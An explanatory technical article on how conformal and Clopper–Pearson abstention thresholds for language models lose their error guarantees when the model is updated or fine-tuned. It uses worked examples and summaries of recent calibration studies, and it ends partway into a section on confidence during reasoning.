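# Why abstention thresholds stop working when a language model is updated or fine-tuned

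## What is an abstention threshold, and what does its guarantee promise?

An abstention threshold is the confidence level below which a language-model system withholds its answer or passes the question to someone else. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, write fluent text whether or not they have the facts, and in fields such as medicine a wrong answer can do more harm than no answer. Machine-learning researchers call this approach of answering only some questions selective prediction. Statistical methods can attach an error guarantee to the threshold, for instance that at most 10% of the answers given will be wrong. But developers set the threshold on one version of a model and then update the model or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. Whether the threshold still works after that depends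 on what exactly is guaranteed, and papers that use the same terms differ on this.

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, built such a system on Gemini Pro, a Google model. In one test question, Gemini Pro has to work out when a woman named Jennifer could have gone to the library, given where witnesses saw her during the day. It writes one answer with randomness off, then ten more with randomness on. The system then prompts it to count how many of the ten mean the same as the first. If the count reaches the threshold, the user gets the first answer. Otherwise the system abstains, for example by replying "I don't know".

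Participation is the share of questions such a system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. A system that receives 100 questions, answers 60 and gets 6 of the 60 wrong has a participation of 60% and a selective risk of 10%. How much participation an operator must give up depends first on the model's error rate. If a model gets 24 questions in 100 wrong and the risk budget (α) is 10%, even a perfect confidence score, which would remove only wrong answers, would have to remove 16 of them. Removing 15 would leave 9 errors in 85 answers, or 10.6%. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, states the general minimum as (μ − α)/(1 − α), the share of questions a system must decline if its error rate without abstention is μ. A better confidence score or a larger calibration set cannot lower this minimum.

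### How a system scores its confidence

Agreement among samples is one of several confidence scores, numbers that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. The score that takes the least computation is the probability that the model assigned to its own words. On a multiple-choice question, this is the probability of the chosen option. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) let its systems answer when that probability was high enough. The score works less well for longer answers, because the probability of a whole text shrinks with every word whether or not the text is right. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues measured the effect on their scheduling questions, many of which drew long answers. With 3,200 calibration questions and the same limit on errors, the system declined about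 22% of questions when it used text probability and about 12% when it used agreement. On trivia questions with short answers, the two scores did about equally well.

Measuring confidence by how often a model's answers agree requires the model to write many answers to deliver one, and a model that repeats the same mistake every time will look confident.

Self-assessment means asking the model about its own ability and taking the probability it gives to "yes". Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, tested this as a filter on mathematics problems and found that the answers it let through were often hardly more accurate than the model's answers overall. They instead train a probe, a small network that uses the model's internal activations to estimate the chance of a right answer.

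An operator who wants to bound the error rate has to compare these scores with graded answers, because a score of 0.9 does not mean that nine in ten such answers are right. The operator does this with a calibration set, which consists of questions with known answers that are kept out of training and used only to set the threshold.

### Split conformal prediction

Most of the guarantees descend from conformal prediction. Its standard form, split conformal prediction, produces a set of candidate answers and leaves the decision to answer or abstain for later. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, give a compact statement of it. For multiple-choice questions the steps are these:

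1. Collect n calibration questions.
2. For each, compute the nonconformity score of the true answer. This is the reverse of a confidence score: higher means that the answer fits the model's output worse. One minus the probability the model gave to the true option will do.
3. Choose α, here the share of misses to tolerate. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the cutoff, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 questions and α = 0.1, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score.
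4. For a new question, keep every option whose score is at or below the cutoff. These options form the prediction set.

Coverage, the share of cases in which the prediction set contains the true answer, is then at least 1 − α. If the calibration and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution, the score of the new question's true answer is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks when ranked with the 99 calibration scores. The prediction set contains the true answer whenever that score is among the lowest 90, which has a probability of 90%. Ties can only raise this probability, and without ties coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1).

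This argument holds even for a poor model, which produces large, unhelpful sets that still contain the true answer 90% of the time. The argument depends entirely on exchangeability, which independent draws from one population satisfy and which an update to the model can break. The 90% is an average over both the possible draws of calibration questions and the new question.

A prediction set becomes an abstention rule if the system answers only when the set has exactly one member. But 90% coverage does not guarantee that 90% of the system's answers are correct. Suppose that, out of 1,000 sets, 100 miss the true answer and 500 have one member. If all 100 misses are among those 500, selective risk is 20%. If they are all in empty sets or sets with several members, the system abstains on them and selective risk is zero. Coverage implies only that selective risk is at most the miss rate divided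 by participation. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, argue for this reason that set coverage is the wrong target for a system that gives one answer or none.

By the same arithmetic, if coverage in the example falls from 90% to 80% and participation doesn't change, the ceiling on selective risk doubles from 20% to 40%. The actual error rate may have risen by much less, or not at all. Lost coverage is a reason to suspect more wrong answers, but measuring them requires counting the errors among the answered questions.

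### Conformal abstention

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues applied the conformal argument to the abstention decision itself, and knew of no earlier work that had. They charge the system a loss of 1 when it answers and is wrong, and 0 when it is right or abstains. Raising the threshold can turn a 1 into a 0 but never the other way round. That one-way behaviour lets them use conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction from missed answers to other losses. The rule is to take the lowest threshold at which

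(wrong answers on the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 covers the worst case, in which the model answers the new question wrongly. With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the operator can tolerate up to 9 wrong answers. The expected loss on a new question is then at most α.

The error rate is measured over all questions, including those on which the system abstained, so it can understate how often the answers it gives are wrong. In the scheduling experiment with a 10% budget, the version that used text probability gave wrong answers to 8.4% of all questions, which is within the budget. But it abstained on 21.9% of them, so about 10.8% of the answers it gave were wrong. Xu and colleagues object more generally that the error rate among answered questions is more useful, because an operator can see which questions the system answered.

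Their own method starts with participation, the share of questions answered. It applies the rank argument above to the confidence scores alone, which fixes participation to within 1/(n + 1) and needs no graded answers. It then uses Bayes' rule to convert participation, the model's accuracy and the share of right answers retained into a lower bound on correctness. This last step is weak because it treats accuracy on the calibration set as the model's true accuracy, and ordinary sampling error can make the measured accuracy too high.

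The simple conformal rule cannot be relied on to control selective risk, because the error rate among accepted answers can rise or fall as the threshold is lowered. If one of ten accepted answers is wrong, the rate is 10%; if a lower threshold admits five more answers, all correct, the rate falls to 6.7%. An earlier method kept a running total, adding 1 − α for each accepted error and subtracting α for each accepted correct answer, where α is the target error rate. It then chose the most permissive threshold with a sufficiently negative total. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, construct an exact counterexample in which that rule exceeds the target error rate. Their corrected method starts from a threshold that separate data have shown to be safe and searches only a limited distance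 beyond it.

### The Clopper–Pearson rule

Several recent papers bound selective risk more directly, with an exact binomial limit. Suppose a threshold is fixed before anyone looks at the calibration data, and the system then answers m of the calibration questions and gets e of them wrong. If the questions are independent draws from one population (a slightly stronger condition than exchangeability), e follows a binomial distribution whose error probability is the true selective risk. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit is the largest selective risk at which e or fewer errors would still occur with probability at least δ, the failure allowance. The threshold passes if this limit is no higher than α. For example, three errors in 100 answers give an observed rate of 3% and, at δ = 0.1, a limit of about 6.6%, so the threshold passes if α is 10%. *COIN* (2025), a method for selective question answering,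 relies on the same intuition that the observed error count should not be very unlikely under the true rate.

An operator will usually test many thresholds to find the most permissive one that passes. Each test has some risk of a misleading result, and these risks add up when the operator picks the most favourable threshold. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, and Dong and Shinnou deal with this by fixing a grid of K candidate thresholds in advance and testing each at δ/K, so that the chance of any limit being too low is at most δ. *I-CALM* (2026) does the same with 101 thresholds from 0 to 1. This correction makes it harder for a threshold to pass. With 20 candidates, the limit for three errors in 100 answers rises from 6.6% to about 10.5%, and the threshold fails. Kotte avoids the correction by testing candidates in a fixed order, strictest first, and stopping at the first failure.

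Published procedures do not always match their proofs. Dong and Shinnou's theorem requires the preset grid and the level δ/K, but their published algorithm tests every observed score at the full δ, so the theorem does not cover it. *COIN* relies on the error rate typically rising as the threshold loosens, which is plausible for a good confidence score but not guaranteed, as the example of the fifteen answers shows.

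### Average error, or a probability of 1 − δ

Basic conformal abstention bounds the error rate averaged over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. The Clopper–Pearson rule instead gives a guarantee about the threshold in use, with probability 1 − δ. This means that at least 1 − δ of possible calibration sets yield a threshold whose error rate is at most α.

An average guarantee can hold even when some calibration sets produce thresholds with much higher error rates. Suppose nine calibration sets in ten produce thresholds with a 5% error rate and the tenth produces one with 50%. The average is 9.5%, so an average guarantee of 10% holds, but an operator with the tenth set would find that half the answers are wrong. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note that an average guarantee implies only a weak probability guarantee: an average bound of 10% ensures only that at most one calibration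 set in five leads to an error rate of 50% or more. They therefore also test versions that use confidence limits.

Papers use the same name for different guarantees. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use "conformal risk control" to mean a bound on an expected loss, as does *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026). Salem and colleagues use it for a Clopper–Pearson rule whose guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ, and Kotte uses it for another rule of that type. Readers therefore have to check what each paper bounds and what it averages over.

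| Method | Quantity it bounds | Form of guarantee | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | Sets that miss the true answer, out of all questions | Average | Xu and colleagues |
| Conformal abstention, basic rule | Wrong answers, out of all questions | Average | Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues |
| Anchored threshold search | Expected wrong answers over expected answers given | Average | Wang and colleagues |
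| Clopper–Pearson on a preset grid | Wrong answers, out of questions answered | Probability 1 − δ | Balaji; Dong and Shinnou |

Balaji points out that a guarantee with probability 1 − δ also holds when no threshold passes, because the system then abstains on everything and makes no errors. If the procedure returns a threshold for only a small share of calibration sets, most or even all of those thresholds can therefore exceed the error budget without violating the guarantee. In one of Balaji's simulations, with a mediocre confidence score and a strict target, the rule returned a threshold for 0.4% of calibration sets, and 69% of those thresholds exceeded the budget. Most such failures were small, with a typical overshoot of 4% to 12% of the target. With a better score and a looser target, the rule returned a threshold 56% of the time and was wrong in 0.3% of those cases. A quoted δ is therefore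 hard to interpret without knowing the share of calibration sets that produce any threshold.

### When the model and the data stay the same

All these guarantees depend on the same model producing the calibration scores and answering the new questions. Dong and Shinnou state this as an assumption, and also require the settings that control randomness in the model's output to stay the same. When these conditions hold, thresholds carry over well to new questions.

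Davidov and colleagues tested whether a threshold set on one sample of questions gives the same abstention rate on another. Their system watches a mathematical solution as the model writes it and stops when a probe's estimate of success drops below the threshold. They split the test questions into random halves, set the threshold on one half to reach a chosen abstention rate, and measured the rate on the other half. They did this 20 times for each of five training runs of the probe. The achieved rate differed from the target by less than 1.2 percentage points on average, for each of two small open models on each of two mathematics benchmarks. The experiment measured how often the system abstains, not how often it is wrong, but it shows that the distribution of scores was similar in both halves, which any error guarantee also requires.

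Error rates measured under fixed conditions are consistent with this. In the scheduling experiment, the agreement-based system with 3,200 calibration questions gave wrong answers to 8.2% of all questions, within its limit of 10%. Balaji tested seven open models of up to 8 billion parameters on school mathematics, re-splitting the data 1,000 times for each combination of model and confidence score. When the Clopper–Pearson rule returned a threshold, the error rate among accepted answers was between 0.53 and 1.07 times the target. The target was lenient, because Balaji set it at each model's estimated overall error rate. At three-quarters of that rate, the rule seldom returned a threshold.

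## Why does changing the model void the guarantee?

An abstention threshold is computed from one model's scores. In the earlier example with 99 calibration questions, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, which would usually be different if another model scored the same questions. *Conformal prediction without knowledge of labeled calibration data* (2025) points out that the order of calibration examples sorted by score depends on the model as well as on the examples.

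Suppose the developer fine-tunes the model but keeps the threshold, and users keep asking the same mix of questions. The scores are no longer exchangeable, even though the questions still are, because the 99 calibration scores come from the old model and the new question's score comes from the fine-tuned one. Swapping the new score with a calibration score changes the joint distribution unless both models produce the same distribution of scores. Without exchangeability, the new score is no longer equally likely to take each of the 100 ranks, which the coverage argument requires.

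*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) proves this for a model whose weights stay fixed while its serving settings change. The proof uses only the fact that exchangeable scores all have the same distribution, so it also applies when the weights change. In the paper's extreme counterexample, every calibration score is 0 and every new score is 1, so the cutoff is 0, no true answer falls at or below it, and coverage is zero.

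The Clopper–Pearson rule has the same weakness, because it uses counts of the old model's answers and errors. The new model may answer different questions and make different mistakes, so the binomial limit does not apply to its error rate.

Other papers, like Dong and Shinnou's, require an unchanged model. The guarantee in *ConformalGuard* (2026), a method for deciding when a classifier should block an action, holds only if the score function is fixed before calibration. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) lists updating an agent between calibration and deployment as one way to break exchangeability.

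### A worked example

In an invented example, an operator uses a model on 1,000 questions with two options each, and has it answer only when its confidence is at least 0.80. An update then doubles the log-odds of every option, which is the logarithm of the odds the model gives that option.

| Old confidence | Questions | Wrong | Confidence after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 or more | 600 | 48 | 0.941 or more |
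| 0.667 to 0.80 | 250 | 72 | 0.80 to 0.941 |
| Below 0.667 | 150 | 80 | Below 0.80 |

Doubling the log-odds squares the odds. A confidence of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1, which become 16 to 1, or 0.941. A confidence of 0.667 means odds of 2 to 1, which become 4 to 1, or 0.80. This is a case of sharpening, a change that pushes a model's probabilities towards 0 and 1. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 has the same effect on a two-option choice. (Temperature is the number by which the serving software divides the model's raw scores before turning them into probabilities.)

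Before the update, the system answers 600 questions and gets 8% of them wrong. If the operator fixed the threshold in advance and allows a 10% failure probability, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the error rate is about 9.6%. This is below the risk budget of 10%, so the threshold passes.

The update doesn't change which option the model prefers on any question, so accuracy stays at 80% and an accuracy test would not detect the change. But 850 questions now reach the 0.80 threshold, and 120 of those answers are wrong, so selective risk is 14.1%, well above the allowed level. As a share of all 1,000 questions, wrong answers rise from 4.8% to 12%. Raising the threshold to 0.941 restores the old decisions, with the same 600 answers and 48 errors.

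In the reverse case, an operator with a looser error budget of 16% sets a threshold of 0.80 on the sharper model, which answers 850 questions and gets 14.1% wrong. An update then halves every log-odds. Only 600 questions now reach 0.80, and 8% of the answers are wrong, which is well within the budget. But the system withholds 250 answers that it used to give, 178 of which were right.

Either update voids the guarantee, although only the sharpening one pushes the error rate over the limit. "Void" means that the operator no longer has reason to expect the error rate to stay within the limit, though it may still do so. Doula and Mühlhäuser also note that a mismatch can lower coverage, raise it or hardly change it. Coverage can move in both directions on a single task. In one fine-tuning run in *Continual Calibration* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026), a stale threshold that had covered 87% of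 true answers on a sentence-comparison task covered 34% after the first round of training and 100% after the last.

Whether an update causes a violation also depends on the target. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), which examines probes that flag prompts, reports 11 headline cases in which the old threshold missed a 1% false-positive target after an update. Five of those cases were within range when the target was 5%.

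### How far coverage can drift

Shihab and colleagues give a bound on the loss. Let F_old(t) be the share of questions on which the old model's nonconformity score for the true answer is at or below t, and let F_new(t) be the same share for the new model. Coverage at a cutoff q is then simply F(q). Keeping q after the update costs F_old(q) − F_new(q). The gap at one point cannot be larger than the largest gap anywhere, so

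coverage loss ≤ largest value of |F_old(t) − F_new(t)| over all t.

Statisticians know the right-hand side as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the two score distributions.

The worked example shows how loose this bound can be. Suppose the nonconformity score is one minus the option's probability and the cutoff is 0.80. With two options, the set then has a single member when the model's confidence is above 0.80, and it misses the true answer on exactly the questions that the system answers wrongly. Coverage falls from 95.2% to 88.0%, a loss of 7.2 points, but the largest gap between the score distributions is at least 17.8 points. That gap occurs among the right answers, where 178 scores fall from above 0.20 to below it as the model grows more confident. This shift loosens the bound but does not reduce coverage.

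To separate the causes, Shihab and colleagues insert an intermediate case, the new model on the old questions. Going from the old model on old questions to the new model on new questions then takes two steps, and the total gap is at most the sum of the gaps at each step:

- The model part is the gap that opens when the model changes and the questions stay the same.
- The data part is the gap that opens when the questions change and the new model stays the same. It is at most the total variation distance between the old and new questions, which is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event.

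For instance, if a new kind of question replaces a tenth of the traffic, the data part is at most 10 points. If users ask the same questions as before, the data part is zero and the whole loss comes from the model part.

This version treats the cutoff as a known quantile. Paul and Kuchibhotla (2026), in *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics*, use a different method to derive a similar bound that allows for a finite calibration set. If the scores are independent and continuous, and all m calibration scores come from one distribution, coverage is at most the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance below the target and at most that distance plus 1/(m + 1) above it. With 99 calibration questions, a 90% target and a distance of 5 percentage points, coverage must be between 85% and 96%.

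*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) bounded the loss of coverage using the total variation distance between sets of scores, and stressed that the change in the scores matters, not the change in the raw data. But total variation can greatly overstate the loss. Paul and Kuchibhotla consider calibration scores at evenly spaced fixed points and a new score drawn uniformly from the same range. The total variation distance is 1, its maximum, so the bound is useless, even though the fraction of scores below any cutoff is nearly the same in both distributions.

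### Do small weight changes mean small score changes?

Shihab and colleagues bound the model part using the distance between the old and new weights. They assume that no score moves by more than a constant L times that distance, and that scores are not too tightly bunched near the cutoff, with a density there of at most M. If no score moves by more than η, only questions that scored within η of the cutoff on one side can cross it in the direction that matters, and these are at most a share Mη of all questions. The model part is therefore at most M × L × (distance between the weights).

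Their score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true answer, which has no upper limit. Doubling the log-odds takes a probability of one in a thousand to about one in a million, raising the score from 6.9 to 13.8, and takes one in a million to about one in a trillion, raising the score from 13.8 to 27.6. Unless the probabilities are kept above some minimum, the same update moves some scores by arbitrarily large amounts, so no constant L exists.

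A fairly easy repair is to use one minus the probability as the score, which ranks the answers in the same order, produces the same prediction sets and leaves the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance unchanged. On this scale, doubling the log-odds of a two-option question changes each score by at most about 0.15.

A harder problem is the size of L. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) shows that standard attention, the operation a language model uses to combine information from different words, has no fixed limit on how fast its output changes as its inputs change. There is a limit if the inputs stay within a bounded range, and it depends on that range. An update, however, changes the weights. *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* (2021) bounds the change in one attention operation by the change in its weight matrices, for inputs of limited size. A finite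 L is therefore plausible if weights and inputs stay within bounds, but such constants generally multiply from layer to layer.

L must also cover the most sensitive weights in the model. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set a few weights to zero in two open models, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose 3,663-fold in the smaller model and about 4,400-fold in the larger. Each increase is equivalent to a rise of more than 8 in the average negative log-probability of each word or word fragment. In five other models, zeroing weights chosen by size alone had no measurable effect. A worst-case constant has to allow for the zeroing of critical weights, even though an ordinary fine-tune does not do this, and a bound built on that constant would probably exceed 100 points for any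 realistic update.

A nearly identical training history does not ensure similar answers either. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) took a small model partway through its initial training, made a copy with weights perturbed at a scale of 0.00001, and trained both for 200 more steps on the same data. The two models then disagreed on 28 of 200 questions about physical common sense, though both scored 56.0%. Because each question has two options, each model must have answered 14 of those 28 correctly. The same perturbation at a later point in training changed no answers. The experiment shows that a developer cannot infer from a small change to the training run that the model part is small. It does not refute the smoothness assumption, because the difference in weights grew during the 200 steps and the experiment did not involve fine-tuning.

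The split into a model part and a data part still holds, because it assumes nothing about weights. Shihab and colleagues' empirical evidence also concerns score distributions, not weights. In their tests on Pythia-1.4B, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance explained 89% of the variation in coverage drift, while the change in accuracy explained 18%. Some of that correlation follows from the definitions, because coverage drift is the gap between the two score distributions at one point. To measure the distance, an operator must run questions with known answers through the new model, which is also required to set a new threshold.

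### Changes of scale and changes of ranking

A new threshold worked perfectly in the example because the update changed the scale of the confidence scores but not their order. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) proves that if a method rescales a model's confidence after training without changing the order, the model still accepts the same questions, with the same error rate, whenever it answers the same share of them. Ranking quality (AUROC), the probability that a right answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one, also stays the same.

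Suppose instead that accuracy stays at 80% after the update and 600 questions still pass the 0.80 threshold, but 75 of those answers are now wrong. Selective risk is then 12.5%. The operator could not detect this by counting how often the system answers, because that number hasn't changed. A stricter threshold helps only if errors are rarer at higher confidence. In the worst case, wrong answers are spread evenly over all confidence levels, so every threshold gives an error rate of 20% and the only way to stay within a 10% limit is to answer nothing. By Kotte's formula, if confidence ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, a system with the same accuracy would need to decline only 11.1% of questions. When an update worsens the ranking, recalibration can bring the error rate back within the limit, but only by making the system answer fewer questions than the old ranking allowed.

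Rabanser and Papernot point out that even uniform sharpening can change how questions rank by confidence when there are more than two options. Suppose the option probabilities are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 for one question, and 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26 for another. The model is slightly more confident on the first. Halving the temperature raises its confidence on the first question to only 0.51, because the top two options are nearly tied, but raises it to 0.63 on the second. Rabanser and Papernot found that such reordering had little effect on selective performance, though they tested mostly on images.

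A model can also rank cases well but give poorly calibrated probabilities. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compares six models for deciding when an assistant should offer a hint, and the one that ranked cases best had the worst-calibrated probabilities. The threshold needed for a 2% false-alarm rate varied more than threefold across the six, so a threshold taken from one model could be badly wrong for another, even if the second model ranks cases well.

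Model updates change which answers are wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive releases of open models, mostly within the same family, and found questions that the old version got right and the new one got wrong, even where average accuracy improved. When asked to name the loudest animal on Earth, for example, Qwen2.5 chose the blue whale, which the test counts as correct, but its successor Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. The old model's low confidence did not fully explain which correct answers became wrong. This is only indirect evidence of a worse confidence ranking, because the new model may have low confidence in its new mistakes, in which case a confidence threshold would still catch them.

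*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) measures reordering directly, but in the grades that models give other systems' output rather than in confidence scores. The rank correlation between versions was 0.61, 0.51 and 0.18 in three model families, where 1 means an identical order. Between 37% and 59% of the items in the top 30% changed. Part of this is noise, since the same version also gives different grades on a second run, but the version change added 12, 14 and 35 percentage points to that noise. A rule that accepts the top 30% works much like an abstention threshold, and adjusting the cutoff would not recover the old selection.

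## How do different kinds of training change a model's confidence?

Whether an update only rescales a model's confidence scores or also changes their order depends partly on how the developer trained the new version. Developers first train a language model to predict text, which is called pretraining, and then apply further methods, together called post-training. Four are common:

- Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of example answers, word by word.
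- Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers and makes the ones that earn a reward more likely.
- Preference optimisation takes pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. The studies below use a version called direct preference optimisation (DPO).
- On-policy distillation has the model write its own answers while a teacher model supplies target probabilities for each word.

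### What each method rewards

Suppose a model is given many two-option questions that it can't tell apart, and option A is right in 70% of them. If the model is calibrated, it would give A a probability of 70% on each question.

Supervised fine-tuning penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. Suppose A is the right answer to 70% of a set of similar questions and B is right for the rest. If the model always gives A a probability of 70% and B 30%, the average penalty is 0.61. If it gives A 99% and B 1%, the penalty is tiny when A is right but very large when B is right, and the average rises to 1.39. The average is lowest when the model gives A exactly 70%. Pretraining uses the same penalty.

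Reinforcement learning often gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B is right the other 30%. A model that picks A with probability p, and B otherwise, gets an average reward of 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest when p is 1. Always choosing A gets the most answers right, but the model's probability no longer reflects that A is wrong 30% of the time. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes that such a reward gives no information about how confident the model should be. Most benchmarks also score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so tuning a model to them encourages guessing, a point that *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) takes from earlier work.

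DPO uses a logarithmic penalty but applies it to the probability that one answer beats another. A constant, β, sets how strongly training keeps the new model close to the old one. If answer A is preferred to answer B in 70% of comparisons, the penalty is lowest when β times the shift in A's log-odds against B equals 0.85. With β at 0.05, the shift is about 17. A model that started out undecided between the two would then give A odds of about 23 million to 1. Real training stops well before that point, but it moves the model toward it.

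The effect of distillation on confidence depends on the information the teacher has. Suppose the teacher is given the answer key and assigns 99% to whichever option is right. The usual training objective (the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence) heavily penalises the student for putting probability where the teacher puts almost none. The student minimises this objective by assigning 86% to option A, which is too high because the student doesn't have the key.

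Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, formalize the first of these arguments. They prove that a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when remapping it can't lower the logarithmic penalty. They then assume, plausibly but without a full proof, that pretraining already makes such easy improvements. Their theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning or DPO, though it doesn't rule it out.

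Their experiments fit this. They measured confidence by agreement among 50 sampled answers per question. Across more than 650 tests on mathematics and trivia, nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, while many post-trained ones were overconfident. In one Mistral-7B lineage, the pretrained model and its supervised fine-tune were both better calibrated than the version further trained with DPO. Step-by-step reasoning made even pretrained models underconfident on mathematics, because their most common answer was usually right but made up only a weak plurality of the 50 samples.

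### Before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made it widely known that post-training can weaken the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, the pretrained GPT-4's confidence generally matched its accuracy, but the match was much worse after post-training. The report doesn't separate the effects of the different post-training steps, and the model is now several generations old.

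*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the calibration error (ECE) of open models on multiple-choice questions. This error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.108 for the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B and 0.167 for the post-trained Qwen2.5-14B. Fitting a single temperature for each model on questions with known answers cut these to 0.015 and 0.023, so most of the error was in the overall scale of the models' confidence.

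They also compared pretrained and post-trained versions of Llama layer by layer. When both versions chose the same option, their internal predictions were nearly the same, but the post-trained version was more confident at the end. When they chose different options, the predictions diverged sharply at a middle layer. Fitting a temperature can correct inflated confidence on the shared answers, but it can't undo a change in which answers are wrong.

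### Three ways of training one model further

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026), a paper from Amazon, provides the most direct comparison. The researchers trained three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on the same data for 1,600 steps each. They used supervised fine-tuning for one copy, reinforcement learning for another and DPO for the third. The reinforcement-learning method was GRPO, which compares several answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely.

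They tested the copies on seven tasks. In four, the model chose a label, and the confidence score was the probability of that label divided by the total probability of all the valid labels. The other three were school mathematics, trivia questions, and trivia questions with documents supplied. For these, the model wrote an answer, and a second prompt asked whether that answer was correct. The score was the probability of "Yes" divided by the total probability of "Yes" and "No".

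| Qwen3-4B, average of seven tasks | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking quality (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

In Xie and colleagues' experiments, supervised fine-tuning improved both calibration and ranking by a wide margin. Reinforcement learning and DPO also lowered calibration error. Reinforcement learning did not change the average ranking, but DPO made it worse. Nearly all of that drop came from school mathematics, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629, and the average over the other six tasks barely changed. These results mostly don't support the abstract's claim that reinforcement learning and DPO degraded confidence reliability.

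Xie and colleagues attribute the lower calibration error to higher accuracy, since a model that is nearly always certain looks better calibrated when it is right more often. This explanation fits the labelling tasks but not the trivia questions without documents, where reinforcement learning cut calibration error from 0.255 to 0.191 while accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. On those trivia questions, the confidence scores themselves changed. When the questions are ranked from least to most confident, the average score in the fourth and fifth tenths fell from nearly 1 to nearly 0, while accuracy in those tenths was below 50% both before and after training.

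The comparison has two limitations. The starting model's last training stage was already reinforcement learning, so the experiment measures the effect of a second round and has no model without reinforcement learning to compare with. The training data also came from the training portions of the benchmarks used for testing and included practice at judging answers right or wrong, so the gain from supervised fine-tuning may be much smaller on other kinds of questions.

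Not every released model is as sharpened as Qwen3-4B. Xie and colleagues tested GLM-4-9B without further training and found a calibration error of 0.086 or less on all four labelling tasks, though the model did badly on trivia.

### A better model with an old threshold

Xie and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows what happens to a fixed threshold, although they designed it for another purpose. Their system answers a trivia question directly if its confidence passes the threshold. Otherwise, it looks up documents first, which takes the place of abstaining. They tested the same thresholds on the starting model and the supervised fine-tune.

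The error rates below are estimates, worked out from the accuracy that Xie and colleagues give for each tenth of the questions.

| Threshold | Looked up, before | Wrong among direct answers, before | Looked up, after | Wrong among direct answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 25.0% | about 34% | 1.6% | about 47% |
| 0.90 | 30.6% | about 31% | 83.5% | about 3% |

Fine-tuning greatly improved the confidence scores on these questions, cutting calibration error from 0.255 to 0.050 and raising AUROC from 0.829 to 0.908. But an operator who kept a threshold of 0.10 would have seen the error rate among direct answers rise from about a third to nearly half. With a threshold of 0.90, the share of questions answered directly would have dropped from 69% to 16.5%.

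Before fine-tuning, most scores were close to 0 or close to 1, so the exact threshold between them hardly mattered. Fine-tuning spread the scores out. Almost none fell below 0.10, even for questions the model was unlikely to answer correctly, and few were above 0.90.

This is the reverse of the sharpening in the 1,000-question example, and it makes the old threshold just as outdated. A claim of better calibration in a release note is therefore a reason to reset the threshold. Here, the operator would benefit from resetting it. By the same estimates, if the operator wants at most 10% of the direct answers to be wrong, the starting model could answer about 27% of the questions directly and the fine-tuned model about 42%.

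### Confidence before and after reasoning

Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and a system can measure their confidence at any point in that chain. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect of training on confidence depends heavily on where the system measures it.

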